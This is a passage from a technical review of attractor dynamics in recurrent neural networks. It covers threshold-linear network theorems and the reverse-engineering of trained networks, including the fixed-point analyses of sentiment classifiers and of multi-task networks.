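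A holist can also explain why a system appears to have parts. An attractor landscape is defined only once one chooses which quantities to hold constant. In the HKB model, holding b/a constant gives a landscape for φ. Beer held the sensory input constant and obtained a map of velocities. A neural network has different attractors under different context signals. On this view, the apparent modules are a single system seen under different fixed conditions.

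An analyst can choose any quantity to hold constant, but some choices give misleading results. Freezing a quantity is safe if it stays constant or changes much more slowly than everything else. Movement frequency in Kelso's experiments can safely be frozen because a metronome can set it. The sensory input to Beer's agent fails this test because the agent's own movement constantly changes it, so Beer had to draw the real paths over the map. In the strongly coupled pair of the previous section, freezing one variable made an unstable state look stable. A landscape that depends on freezing something the system itself changes quickly is partly an artefact of the analysis.

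Some attractors do look like good candidates for modules. Bechtel discusses a proposal by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, based on experiments in which electrical stimulation of the cortex disrupts speech. Stimulation near the motor cortex interferes with the movements of speech, and stimulation farther away affects grammar and meaning. Deacon suggested that areas where stimulation has the same effect are linked by recurrent connections, which may make each group an attractor system. Each group would settle into a state and pass the result towards the areas that control movement. Groups whose members lie close together would settle faster, which might suit them to quick processes.

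Showing that sets of attractors can act as modules may only restate in dynamical terms what psychologists had already described with boxes and arrows, without explaining anything. Eliasmith quotes a warning from developmental psychologists that "we may mistake translation for explanation", and criticises work that applies words such as "chaos" and "attractor" to personality or anxiety without measuring anything. Deacon's proposal is better because it links settling time to anatomy, but it too would be only a translation if nobody could locate the attractors or measure how fast activity approaches them.

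An attractor module explains something only if it supports predictions that its name alone does not. Researchers should be able to find the module with inputs fixed at values the system actually receives, show that other tasks use it too, and disrupt it so that the tasks that use it fail while others continue. Whether small dynamical circuits keep their attractors when embedded in a larger network is a mathematical question with exact answers for some networks.

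## Mathematical results on combining small dynamical circuits

The most complete results are about threshold-linear networks (TLNs), in which the activity xᵢ of neuron i obeys

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + [Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ]₊.

Here Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, bᵢ is a constant external input, and [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron responds linearly when its total input is positive, and otherwise its activity decays towards zero. For any given set of active neurons, the equation is linear and, apart from rare coincidences in the weights, has at most one fixed point.

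*Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks* (Curto, Geneson and Morrison, 2018) studies TLNs in which all connections are inhibitory. A set of neurons has a fixed point in the full network if its own equations give every neuron in the set a positive activity, and if every neuron outside the set then receives a total input of zero or less. Only the second condition depends on the rest of the network. The outside neurons are silent at the fixed point, so they cannot move it or change its stability, but they can abolish it by turning on. One can therefore find the possible fixed points of a group by studying it alone, and then check which survive in the larger network.

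### Predicting attractors from a graph

In a combinatorial threshold-linear network (CTLN), a directed graph determines all the weights. Wᵢⱼ is −1 + ε if the graph has an arrow from j to i and −1 − δ if it does not, where δ is positive and ε lies between 0 and δ/(δ + 1). An arrow therefore means weaker inhibition, and activity tends to follow the arrows. Every neuron receives the same positive input θ. *Core motifs predict dynamic attractors in combinatorial threshold-linear networks* (Parmelee, Moore and colleagues, 2022) usually uses ε = 0.25, δ = 0.5 and θ = 1, so the weights are −0.75 with an arrow and −1.5 without.

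One of their graphs has four neurons, with a cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 and one more arrow, 3 → 4. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 have equal activity x and neuron 4 is silent. Each active neuron receives one weak and one strong inhibitory connection, so x = 1 − 2.25x, which gives x ≈ 0.308. Neuron 4 has a net input of 1 − 3.75x ≈ −0.154 and stays silent, so the fixed point survives. The network has three fixed points.

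| Active neurons | Activity of each | Input to each silent neuron | Behaviour nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | returns to the fixed point |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.308 | −0.154 | spirals out to a limit cycle |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.211 | (none silent) | goes to one of the two attractors |

The cycle's fixed point has eigenvalues 0.125 ± 0.65i, so the state spirals away from it and settles into an oscillation in which neurons 1, 2 and 3 peak in turn. If neuron 4 received a second arrow from the cycle, its input would be +0.077, so it would turn on and the cycle's fixed point would disappear. In general, a cycle's fixed point survives in a CTLN only if no outside neuron receives arrows from two or more of the cycle's neurons.

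A core motif is a subgraph that, on its own, has only one fixed point, at which all its neurons are active. Neuron 4 and the three-neuron cycle are core motifs, but the whole graph is not, because it has three fixed points. Parmelee and colleagues proposed that a network has one attractor for each core motif whose fixed point survives in the full network.

Parmelee and colleagues tested this on all 152 five-neuron graphs that have no two-way arrows and in which every neuron has an outgoing arrow. These networks have no stable fixed points, so any attractor must be an oscillation or something more complicated. From the graphs, they predicted 191 attractors. In simulations from many starting states, they found 185 of these and no others. When they raised δ to 1.25, the six missing attractors also appeared. The 185 attractors fell into only 25 classes, and within a class the activity was nearly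 identical even when the networks differed elsewhere. This is good evidence that an attractor can be a reusable part, at least in networks of five neurons.

Theorems establish the fixed points, but the link between core motifs and attractors is still a hypothesis with known exceptions. Parmelee and colleagues found three graphs with two-way arrows that oscillate without any surviving core motif, and some highly symmetric graphs in which one core motif has two attractors. *Predicting neural network dynamics via graphical analysis* (Morrison and Curto, 2018) also gives an algorithm that predicts the order in which neurons become active.

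### Gluing rules

Curto and colleagues proved rules for three cases of CTLNs built from smaller graphs. The rules require uniform wiring between components, so if one neuron in component A sends an arrow to one neuron in component B, every neuron in A must send an arrow to every neuron in B.

- In a disjoint union there are no arrows between components. One gets every fixed point of the whole by choosing a fixed point from one or more components and combining their active neurons. If component i has Fᵢ fixed points, the whole has (F₁ + 1)(F₂ + 1)… − 1.
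- In a clique union all components send arrows to one another. Every fixed point of the whole combines one from each component, so there are F₁ × F₂ × ….
- In a cyclic union each component sends arrows only to the next one around a loop. The fixed points combine as in a clique union.

A pair of neurons with no arrow between them has two stable states, each with one neuron active, and an unstable fixed point with both active, so it can store one bit. A clique union with two such pairs as components has 3 × 3 = 9 fixed points. Four are stable, each with one active neuron in each pair, so the network still stores two separate bits. The activity of an active neuron in these states settles at 0.571, compared with 1 in a pair on its own.

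A disjoint union of the same pairs has 4 × 4 − 1 = 15 fixed points. Four of these are stable too, but each has only one active neuron in the whole network, because neurons with no arrow between them strongly inhibit each other, so the pairs no longer store separate bits. Neither network has any other attractors, because a CTLN cannot oscillate if all its arrows run both ways or if it has no arrows, as *Combinatorial geometry of neural codes, neural data analysis, and neural networks* (2022) explains.

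The rules preserve fixed points but not always their stability. For example, a single neuron has one stable fixed point, so its activity settles. The three-neuron cycle is a cyclic union of three single neurons. It also has one fixed point, as the rule predicts, but that point is unstable and the network oscillates instead of settling.

Less is known about other uniform wirings. Curto and colleagues proved that the whole network can have a fixed point with all neurons active only if each component has one. They conjecture that the converse holds whenever the graph of connections between components, with one node per component, also has such a fixed point. When that graph has none, the pattern of connections between components is not enough to determine whether the whole network has one. For example, one five-node graph has no fixed point with all nodes active, but replacing two of the nodes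 with pairs of neurons creates one.

### Weights beyond the graph

These results depend on a CTLN having only two connection strengths. *Robust motifs of threshold-linear networks* (2019) gives an example where changing the weights on a fixed graph changes the attractors. A three-neuron cycle sends two arrows to a fourth neuron. When both of those weights are −0.999, the cycle's oscillation and a stable state of the fourth neuron are both attractors, but at −0.9 only the stable state remains. Between these two settings, the fourth neuron's input at the cycle's fixed point rises from about −0.06 to just above zero.

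Geneson (2025), in *Stable non-minimal fixed points of threshold-linear networks*, disproved a more general conjecture, that the neurons active at a stable fixed point of a TLN never include a smaller set with a fixed point of its own. His counterexample is an inhibitory network of three neurons that can settle with either neuron 2 alone or all three active. The three-neuron state is only just stable. Geneson's characteristic equation implies that disturbances to it die away at a rate of about 0.0015, compared with 1 for the single-neuron state. However, he proved that both states survive small changes to the weights.

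For CTLNs the conjecture may still hold. It would follow from a second conjecture, that stable fixed points occur only in cliques (groups with arrows both ways between every pair) whose members do not all send arrows to the same outside neuron. According to Geneson, mathematicians have proved the second conjecture for up to four neurons. For larger graphs that mix one-way and two-way arrows, the proof requires δ to exceed ε(n² − n − 1)/(1 − ε). With five neurons and ε = 0.25, δ must exceed about 6.3, far above its usual value of 0.5.

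Engineers can also choose weights so that the proofs apply. *Associative Memory System via Threshold Linear Networks* (2026) arranges neurons in a line so that each neighbouring pair forms an attractor, with a saddle on every three consecutive neurons. It is less clear how well the theory applies to biological networks. *Diverse mean-field dynamics of clustered, inhibition-stabilized Hawkes networks via combinatorial threshold-linear networks* (2025) argues informally that a model with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons approaches a CTLN as inhibition becomes faster. But Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody has shown that networks of spiking neurons inherit attractors from glued pieces.

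### Motifs under changing input

The graph rules assume a constant input. Dehghani (2026), in *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs*, asks what small circuits can do when the input changes at every step. Inputs also change in excitable network attractors, where they push a network from one stable state to another, but Dehghani studies all the transformations that input sequences can produce rather than individual trajectories.

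He uses two circuits that neuroscientists often regard as basic building blocks. The normalisation circuit, which divides its input by its own pooled activity, has four possible states, numbered 0 to 3. An input d moves it from state s to 2d/(2 + s), rounded to the nearest whole number. The winner-take-all circuit has two competing populations and a shared inhibitory unit. Each of the three is either on or off, which gives eight states.

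Each input maps each state to the next, and a sequence of inputs composes these maps. Dehghani enumerates all the maps that such sequences can produce, which together form the transition monoid. Both circuits settle into a fixed state under any constant input. The question is whether repeating some sequence of inputs can still make the state cycle.

The winner-take-all circuit can record whether it has received an odd or even number of repetitions of a pair of inputs. Suppose population 1 is on, and each pair consists of one step with no drive followed by one step that drives population 1. Each pair switches the inhibitory unit from off to on, or from on to off. Dehghani describes this as a fixed winner with a toggling inhibitory gate, but that is accurate only at the end of each pair. When inhibition starts on, population 1 switches off during the step without drive, and the next input turns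 it back on.

The two circuits together have 32 joint states. Dehghani calls a cycle composite if the states of both circuits change along it. He counted the sets of joint states that some input sequence permutes, and how many of these permutations change the states of both circuits. The permutations changed both circuits in none of the 34 sets when the circuits were uncoupled, in 15 of 46 when the normalisation circuit controlled the input to the winner-take-all circuit, and in 35 of 57 when the winner-take-all circuit controlled the input to the normalisation circuit.

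To test whether this depended on how he had joined the two circuits, he tried every interface from the winner-take-all circuit to the normalisation circuit. An interface assigns one of four inputs to each of eight states, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 interfaces. Composite cycles appeared for 65,278 of them. The 258 exceptions are the 256 interfaces that use only the two middle inputs, plus the two that deliver only the lowest or only the highest input. For 43,008 interfaces, the shortest cycle was composite.

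Dehghani concludes that his main composite cycle belongs to neither circuit separately, but his maps support a more modest conclusion. In that coupling, only the winner-take-all circuit influences the other. The input sequence that produces the composite cycle also makes the winner-take-all circuit alternate on its own, and the normalisation circuit follows it. Someone who knew both circuits and the interface could therefore predict the result by treating the winner-take-all circuit as an input to the normalisation circuit. A cycle he found with the opposite coupling is better evidence that combining the circuits produces something new, because it has four steps and neither circuit alone has a cycle of more than two.

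The enumeration is exact for these finite models, but a different rounding rule or update order could change the result. When each circuit controls the other, the default interfaces produce a three-step cycle if both circuits update at once, but not if they take turns. A continuous network has no equivalent of this choice. In the mutually coupled models, the interfaces also replace the external input, so each model repeats a single map. Dehghani checked more than 50 million such cases, but none of them includes two circuits that influence each other while their input changes, as parts of a trained recurrent network usually would.

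### Low-rank networks and populations

In the simplest low-rank network, the recurrent connections drive activity in only one direction, and the weights are Wᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/N. Unit j contributes to a shared signal κ with strength nⱼ, and unit i receives that signal with strength mᵢ. Suppose two inputs, A and B, also reach unit i with strengths aᵢ and bᵢ.

If all the units draw these four numbers from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, a very large network obeys

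dκ/dt = −κ + g(cₘκ + c_A v_A + c_B v_B).

Time is in units of τ, and v_A and v_B are the inputs smoothed by the units' leak. The constants cₘ, c_A and c_B are the covariances of n with m, a and b, and g is the average slope of the units' response curves. The thousands of units affect the dynamics only through these covariances and this slope.

*The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics* (Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues, 2022) uses "population" for a group of units whose connection strengths come from one such distribution. The units share the statistics of their connections, but they need not have similar weights, be neighbours or connect mainly to one another.

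Dubreuil and colleagues trained low-rank networks on several tasks, fitted distributions to the trained connections, and drew new random networks from the fits. Networks drawn from a single Gaussian population could still make simple perceptual decisions, make decisions that combine two senses, and hold a graded quantity in memory. Two tasks needed more than one population: judging whether two stimuli separated by a delay match, and making a decision based on whichever input the context makes relevant.

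The equation for κ suggests why context is difficult for a single population. A context signal can lower g by pushing units onto the flat parts of their response curves, but this weakens A and B by the same factor. Suppose instead that there are two populations of equal size, and that A affects κ only through population 1 and B only through population 2. If the context signal sets g to 0.9 in population 1 and 0.1 in population 2, A has nine times as much influence as B, other things being equal, and the opposite context reverses the ratio.

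Both populations in this example contribute to the same κ, and neither has dynamics of its own. Silencing population 2 would still remove the influence of B and leave that of A, so a lesion can reveal a functional part that is not a separate dynamical system. The number of populations also depends on the family of distributions one fits, because enough Gaussian populations can approximate almost any distribution. When networks drawn from a single Gaussian fail, the trained solution needed more structure, but a different single-population network might still be able to do the task.

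### What the theorems allow

These results allow one to infer a whole network's behaviour from its parts when the coupling meets specific conditions. In a CTLN, one must know that silent neurons stay silent or that the connections between components are uniform. In a one-way cascade, one must know which inputs the upstream part delivers, and in a large low-rank network, the statistics of each population's connections.

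Trained networks usually have many different weights and connections in both directions, so researchers need to check such conditions for each network. When the conditions fail, as they do for the earlier pair of equations at strong coupling, finding an attractor in an isolated group is not evidence that the full network has it.

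## Trained networks explained by a single attractor

Training specifies what a network must output but not how it computes it, and the trained weights rarely meet the conditions of the theorems on small circuits. Researchers therefore look for states at which the trained network's activity barely changes, and ask whether these states form a single structure that explains the network's behaviour.

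### How to find the fixed points

The usual four-step method for minimising q, half the squared speed of the state under a constant input, comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012).

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Start an optimiser at many of these states and let it move x downhill on q, whichever way the network itself would go.
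3. Keep the end points where q is close to zero.
4. Linearise around each one and read off from the eigenvalues which directions attract and which repel.

This search also finds saddles, which matter for switching between attractors. Simply running the network forwards or backwards would miss them.

The optimiser sometimes stops at a minimum where q is small but not zero. Such a point may be the "ghost" of a fixed point that has vanished in a bifurcation. The self-exciting unit from the first section has such a ghost. Its lower attractor vanishes at an input of about 0.53, but at 0.55 the state takes about 26 time constants to rise from the attractor's old position, −1.915, to zero, compared with about three at an input of 1. A search that discarded every point with non-zero speed would miss the cause of this delay.

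Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Brief pulses on three input lines set the bits to +1 or −1, and each bit has to ignore the other two lines. The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two have four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the network uses the saddles, they gradually increased the pulse that flips one bit. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other attractor.

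Three separate one-bit memories, each with two attractors and an unstable point, would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points: eight attractors, twelve saddles with one unstable direction, six saddles with two, and one point with three unstable directions. The trained network has the eight attractors but a different set of saddles. Treating it as three independent bits would correctly predict where it settles but mispredict the routes between those states.

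Another of their networks, with 200 units, produces a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. Under each input, a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation has two unstable directions, and the imaginary part of its unstable eigenvalues closely matches the output frequency. The explanation therefore needs 51 fixed points, each existing only under its own input.

A third network, with 100 units, outputs the average of the last two pulses, so it must store two continuous values. Training produced a two-dimensional surface of slow points with only two fixed points on it, whereas a designer might have used a plane of fixed points. The state barely drifts along this surface during a trial of about 30 seconds, although the drift is visible over 1,000 seconds. When Sussillo and Barak added noise to the weights, the drift became faster but the surface remained. Attractors in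 trained networks are often approximate in this way, and whether they count as attractors depends on how long the task lasts.

### Adding up sentiment along a line

The clearest success on real data is sentiment classification. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks to classify text as positive or negative. They used vanilla RNNs and three architectures with gates that control how much of the old state each step keeps: the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN. The data were 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

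Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components capture about 90% of the variance in its activity. When they set the input to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a curve. If the network received no more words, it came almost to rest within a few steps from any state typical of the task.

A line attractor must also preserve differences in position along the line. Each step multiplies a small displacement by an eigenvalue λ, so the displacement fades with a time constant of |1/ln|λ|| tokens. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two about 100, and the rest less. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, a displacement retains about 84% of its size along the slowest direction and 17% along a direction with a time constant of 100 tokens.

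The lasting effect of a word x is approximately r₁(ℓ₁ · J_in x), where J_in is the sensitivity of the state to the input. The right eigenvector r₁ is the direction in state space along which changes decay most slowly. The product of the left eigenvector ℓ₁ with J_in x measures how far the word moves the state in that direction. This product had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral words. The vector r₁ pointed along the line of fixed points, which was also aligned with the network's readout. The network therefore adds a signed amount for each word and outputs the total.

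Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this mechanism in nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset. One exception was the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. They also compared the networks' accuracy with that of a "bag of words" model, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order.

| Test accuracy (%) | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
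| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

On IMDB, a bag-of-words model outperforms every network. A weighted word count can almost solve the task, so a network needs little more than a running total. The task may therefore explain why the same line attractor appeared in so many networks, which makes the result weaker evidence that recurrent networks in general tend to form a single attractor.

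The linear description cannot replace the network. Linearising around the nearest fixed point predicted the LSTM's next state to within about 10%, but the errors accumulated over a document, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the failure came from the approximation rather than from linear models being too weak for the task.

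The line generalises to more than two categories. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort texts into N classes have attractors that form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three classes. N − 1 dimensions are enough because adding equal evidence for every class does not change the network's answer.

### What "not" does to the line

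A pure sum of word values cannot distinguish "not bad" from "bad, not". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of Yelp reviews and found that the accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4%, to close to that of a bag-of-words model. Some of the network's performance therefore depended on word order, and the line attractor did not explain this dependence.

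The researchers first trained a network on an artificial language. Its ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, an intensifier doubled the value of the next word, and a negator reversed the sign of the next four. Ordinary words moved the network's state along a line. The two modifiers pushed the state off the line, to places where the same word had a different effect. It stayed off the line for one step after an intensifier and four steps after a negator, which is how long each change in meaning lasted. When the researchers removed the part of the next word's effect that lay in these directions off the line, the modifiers no longer worked.

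They did not know in advance which words acted as modifiers in the GRU, so they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_in, the network's sensitivity to the next word. Words such as "not", "never" and "very" stood out, along with less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning". After the direction of the line was removed, two dimensions captured 96.2% of the variance in the displacements these words caused. Negators and intensifiers occupied different parts of this plane. After "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line within 5 to 10 steps.

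The top two principal components of the network's activity did not contain these excursions, so someone who looked only at those components would have concluded that the line explained the whole computation. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also added modifier effects to the bag-of-words model, which then recovered more than 90% of the GRU's advantage. The improved explanation has two parts with different time scales and functions: the line stores the total, and the plane briefly changes how much the next words add to it. This is already a componential description, although both parts are subspaces of one network and probably share units.

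### Excitable network attractors

A network that has to remember one of several discrete states needs more than one stable point, but one can still describe these points together as a single object. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, treat the stable points as the nodes of a directed graph. An arrow runs from one point to another if a push of size δ or less can move the state from the first point into the second's basin. The size of the smallest push that works is the connection's threshold. Inputs can push the state only in certain directions, so Ceni and colleagues also define an input-driven threshold based only on pushes in those directions. The pushes of 0.7 and 1.3 that flipped a bit in the earlier pair of coupled equations are thresholds of this kind.

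Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2020), in *Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, show how to build such an object for almost any graph. They use one cell per state, and only that cell is active in that state. With their default parameters, an active cell has an activity of 1, and a cell turns on when its total drive reaches about 0.5. An active cell keeps itself on with a weight of 1 and sends 0.3 to every cell that its arrows point to. This leaves each of those cells at 0.3, too low to turn on. If an input of 0.4 raises one of them to 0.7, it turns on and sends −0.7 to the previously active cell. That cell's total drive falls to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so it turns off, completing the transition.

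Ashwin and Postlethwaite's theorem covers graphs with no arrows from a state to itself, no arrows both ways between two states, and no triangles in which one state leads to two others and one of those leads to the other. It holds for a piecewise linear response curve, and they support the smooth case with numerical examples. The flip-flop task violates the second condition, because a bit that can switch on must also be able to switch off. They cite an earlier design of theirs that allows two-way arrows but needs more dimensions.

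The graph describes the whole network, but it is also easy to divide into parts. Silencing one cell removes one state and leaves the others in place, because that cell has no output in any other state. This is a result of how the network was constructed, and there is no reason to expect it in a trained network, where each state usually involves many units.

Ceni and colleagues illustrate the choice of description with a network they built by hand to store two bits. It consists of two independent pairs of neurons. Each pair has five fixed points, so the network has 25, of which four are stable. The network can be described exactly as either a graph with four states or two switches. The graph grows faster as bits are added, because a memory with k bits has 2ᵏ states and k × 2ᵏ transitions that flip one bit. For ten bits, the graph has 1,024 states and 10,240 transitions, compared with ten switches.

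They also trained echo state networks, in which the recurrent weights start out random, training adjusts only the output weights, and the output feeds back into the network. Each network had 500 units and had to store two bits. In one accurate network, the stable points lay in a plane, but the inputs switched the state between these points by pushing it out of the plane, much as "not" pushed the sentiment network's state off its line.

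In another network, the graph explained a visible error. It contained two stable points that the task did not require, and when an input sent the network to one of them, the output was (−0.84, −0.40) instead of (−1, −1).

The whole graph describes this network better than two separate memories, one of them faulty, because the fault does not belong to either bit. Reversing every sign leaves the network's equation unchanged, so its stable points come in mirror pairs. If the network were two separate memories and one had an extra state, that state would have a mirror image, and both would combine with each state of the other memory to make at least eight stable points. The network has six, if the search found them all.

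The graph can also predict sensitivity to noise. Ceni and colleagues compared two networks with about the same training error, one of which had easily triggered connections that the task did not need. That network broke down at a noise level of 0.08, while the other lasted until 0.14. Training error alone would not have predicted this difference, but a comparison of two networks cannot show how reliable such predictions are.

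### One sheet for many tasks

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* describes networks that perform many tasks with a single attractor. Each network receives noisy measurements of a hidden point and has to determine which side of several boundaries the point lies on. Each boundary defines a separate classification task, but all the tasks concern the same point. For a point with two coordinates, the trained networks developed a two-dimensional continuous attractor, a sheet on which the position of the network's state represents the position of the point.

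The study's theorem says that a system that solves enough such tasks optimally must represent the point's coordinates. A simple case shows why. Suppose each measurement has independent Gaussian noise of size σ in every coordinate, all locations are equally likely beforehand, and the average of t measurements is m. For a boundary c · x = b, with c of length 1, the probability that the point lies on the positive side is

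P = Φ(√t (c · m − b)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and t = 4, an average that lies 0.5 beyond the boundary gives P = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. One can also work backwards from P to the distance from the boundary. Distances from two boundaries that are not parallel determine m completely, so a state from which both probabilities can be read must contain both coordinates, and any further boundary can use them too.

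The result depends on the number of tasks, the noise and the time available. There must be at least as many independent boundaries as coordinates. Without noise, the correct answers are yes or no and do not reveal the distance. If the measurements continue for very long, most probabilities approach 0 or 1, and a small error in the output corresponds to a large error in distance.

The argument shows what information the state must contain, but not which dynamics maintain it. A network could keep the two coordinates on one sheet or in two separate line attractors, and these descriptions are equivalent if the coordinates do not influence each other. The tasks also share all their relevant evidence, so training on them puts little pressure on the network to develop separate mechanisms. Tasks with different rules, which Driscoll and colleagues used to study shared motifs, are a harder test of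 whether one attractor can support all the tasks.

### Stable trajectories that do not settle

Some computations require a network's activity to keep changing at the right times instead of settling into a fixed state. In 2013 the neuroscientists Rodrigo Laje and Dean Buonomano trained a recurrent network to follow a long trajectory reliably after a brief input. They started with random connections strong enough to make the network chaotic, so small disturbances grew and noisy runs diverged. They recorded one run of this untrained network, then trained its recurrent connections to reproduce that trajectory despite noise.

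In one demonstration, a network's output drew the handwritten word "chaos" after one input and "neuron" after another. After training, when a perturbation knocked the state off its path partway through a word, the state returned to the path and the network finished the word. Fixed points would not explain this recovery, which depends on neighbouring trajectories converging on a moving state.

Near such a trajectory x(t), a small displacement obeys dδ/dt = J(x(t))δ, where the Jacobian J changes as the state moves. Displacements away from the path can grow temporarily, as long as they shrink overall. The velocity dx/dt obeys the same equation, so a state pushed ahead along the path stays ahead in time. A perturbation test should therefore measure separately whether the network returns to its path and whether its timing has shifted.

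This explanation is systemic because it refers to the path of the whole state, but it does not involve a conventional attractor. Although the two words use the same units, one could still treat each stable trajectory as a separate dynamical component, or look for subspaces that control the pen's horizontal and vertical movement. The perturbation test shows that the trajectory is stable, but not whether it can be divided.

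### Where the fixed-point search fails

The search for fixed points requires an input that stays constant long enough for those points to influence the network's state. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* meets this condition by analysing periods with and without a cue separately. In sentiment classification, however, the input changes with every word, and the fixed points are calculated for zero input. They are still informative because the state settles quickly and neutral words barely move it, but if every input moved the state a long way, the network might never come near its zero-input fixed points.

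If conditions change slowly, one can follow the moving fixed points. Wernecke and Gros (2015), in *Slow points and adiabatic fixed points in recurrent neural networks*, study small networks in which slow changes in the neurons' own gains and thresholds change the attractors. A slow process can also destroy a fixed point and leave behind a region that still guides the state. Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2017), in *Transiently attracting states in recurrent neural networks*, note that finding all such regions is computationally difficult in large systems. For faster inputs, *An Investigation of the Dynamical Transitions in Harmonically Driven Random Networks* gives a method for tracking stationary points while the input oscillates. But if the fixed points move faster than the state can follow, their positions at one instant do not determine where the state goes.

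Limit cycles and fast transients cause a different problem, because q is not small anywhere along them. Sussillo and Barak could explain their sine waves because each had a suitable fixed point in the middle, and they checked that the linear approximation still held at the oscillation itself. In more than two dimensions, a cycle need not surround a fixed point. A search started from states on a fast trajectory may also converge to a distant slow point that the network never visits.

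Finding a fixed point therefore does not by itself show that the network uses it. Sussillo and Barak used pulses of increasing size to provide evidence that a network used a saddle, and a similar intervention could test whether a network uses a supposed line or sheet attractor for its computation. When the input selects the task, one also has to follow the fixed points from one input to another to find out whether two tasks use the same attractor or only similar ones.

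## Experiments on networks trained for many tasks

Testing whether two tasks use the same attractor requires a network that performs both. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks adapted from experiments on animals. Some tasks required a response toward a stimulus or in the opposite direction, either immediately or after a delay. Others required choosing the stronger of two stimuli or deciding whether two successive stimuli matched. Each task had its own rule input, which was on whenever the network had to perform that task.

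Yang and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied between stimuli in each task, and found that the units fell into about 15 clusters, each involved mainly in one subset of tasks. They then silenced the clusters one at a time and found that one was specialised for tasks that required an opposite response. In two other tasks, the network had to use one kind of stimulus and ignore another. Silencing one group of units abolished performance on only the first of these tasks, silencing another group abolished performance on only the second, and silencing a third impaired performance on all the decision tasks.

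Some rule inputs could be added and subtracted. The network could respond in the direction opposite a remembered stimulus when, instead of that task's own rule input, it received the input for an opposite response, plus the one for a remembered stimulus, minus the one for a visible stimulus. This shows that these rule inputs have an additive structure. It does not show that the network could perform an unfamiliar task, because it had already trained on this one. The same arithmetic failed for a task that required comparing two stimuli.

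The number of clusters also depended on the type of unit in the network. More than 80% of the networks whose units had no upper limit on their activity had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those whose units saturated had only two, the minimum that the method allowed. A lesion that harms a set of tasks also doesn't show what the silenced units were doing. They might have held an attractor, set a decision boundary or passed on a signal.

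### Fifteen tasks and their inputs

Driscoll and colleagues looked for the dynamics behind the clusters. They kept 15 of the tasks in a modified form.

| Family | Tasks | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | DelayPro, DelayAnti | After a delay, respond towards the stimulus (Pro) or in the opposite direction (Anti) while it is still present |
| Memory response | MemoryPro, MemoryAnti | The same, but after the stimulus has disappeared |
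| Reaction | ReactPro, ReactAnti | The same, but as soon as the stimulus appears |
| Decision | IntegrationModality1, IntegrationModality2, IntegrationMultimodal, ContextIntModality1, ContextIntModality2 | Respond towards the stronger of two successive stimuli, using one or both modalities |
| Matching | ReactMatch2Sample, ReactNonMatch2Sample, ReactCategoryPro, ReactCategoryAnti | Respond towards the second stimulus at once if the pair satisfies the rule |

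A modality is one of two stimulus channels, comparable to colour and motion. Each channel represents a stimulus's direction θ and strength A by two numbers, A sin θ and A cos θ. Two simultaneous stimuli in the same channel would add up to a single stimulus, so Driscoll and colleagues had to drop the other five tasks.

The network receives 20 inputs: four for the stimuli, one for fixation, and 15 for the rule. The fixation input usually drops from 1 to 0 when it is time to respond. The rule input for the current task is 1 and the other 14 are 0. No two rules resemble each other in this code, so any similarity in how the network processes two tasks must come from learning. Three outputs give the direction of the response and whether the network is responding.

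The state h obeys

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b + ξ), with σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ),

where ξ is noise. The function σ, called softplus, is always positive, so a unit's activity can approach zero but cannot be negative. A response counts as correct if it lies within 18° of the target and does not come too early. The two ContextInt tasks appeared five times as often as the others in training. Without this, the network tended to weigh both modalities equally, which is right about 75% of the time.

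Apart from noise, the inputs change only between periods of a trial, so one can search for fixed points within each period in the way described earlier. A MemoryPro trial has four periods: context (the rule is on but there is no stimulus yet), stimulus, memory and response. The simplest examples come from networks of 256 units trained on one or two tasks, and most of the 15-task results come from a network of 128 units.

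### One ring for remembering and responding

In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the state first settles in each trial at a stable fixed point in the middle of a ring of other fixed points. When a stimulus appears, the state moves towards a new fixed point whose position depends on the stimulus direction. When the stimulus disappears, the state moves onto the ring and stays near the point for that direction.

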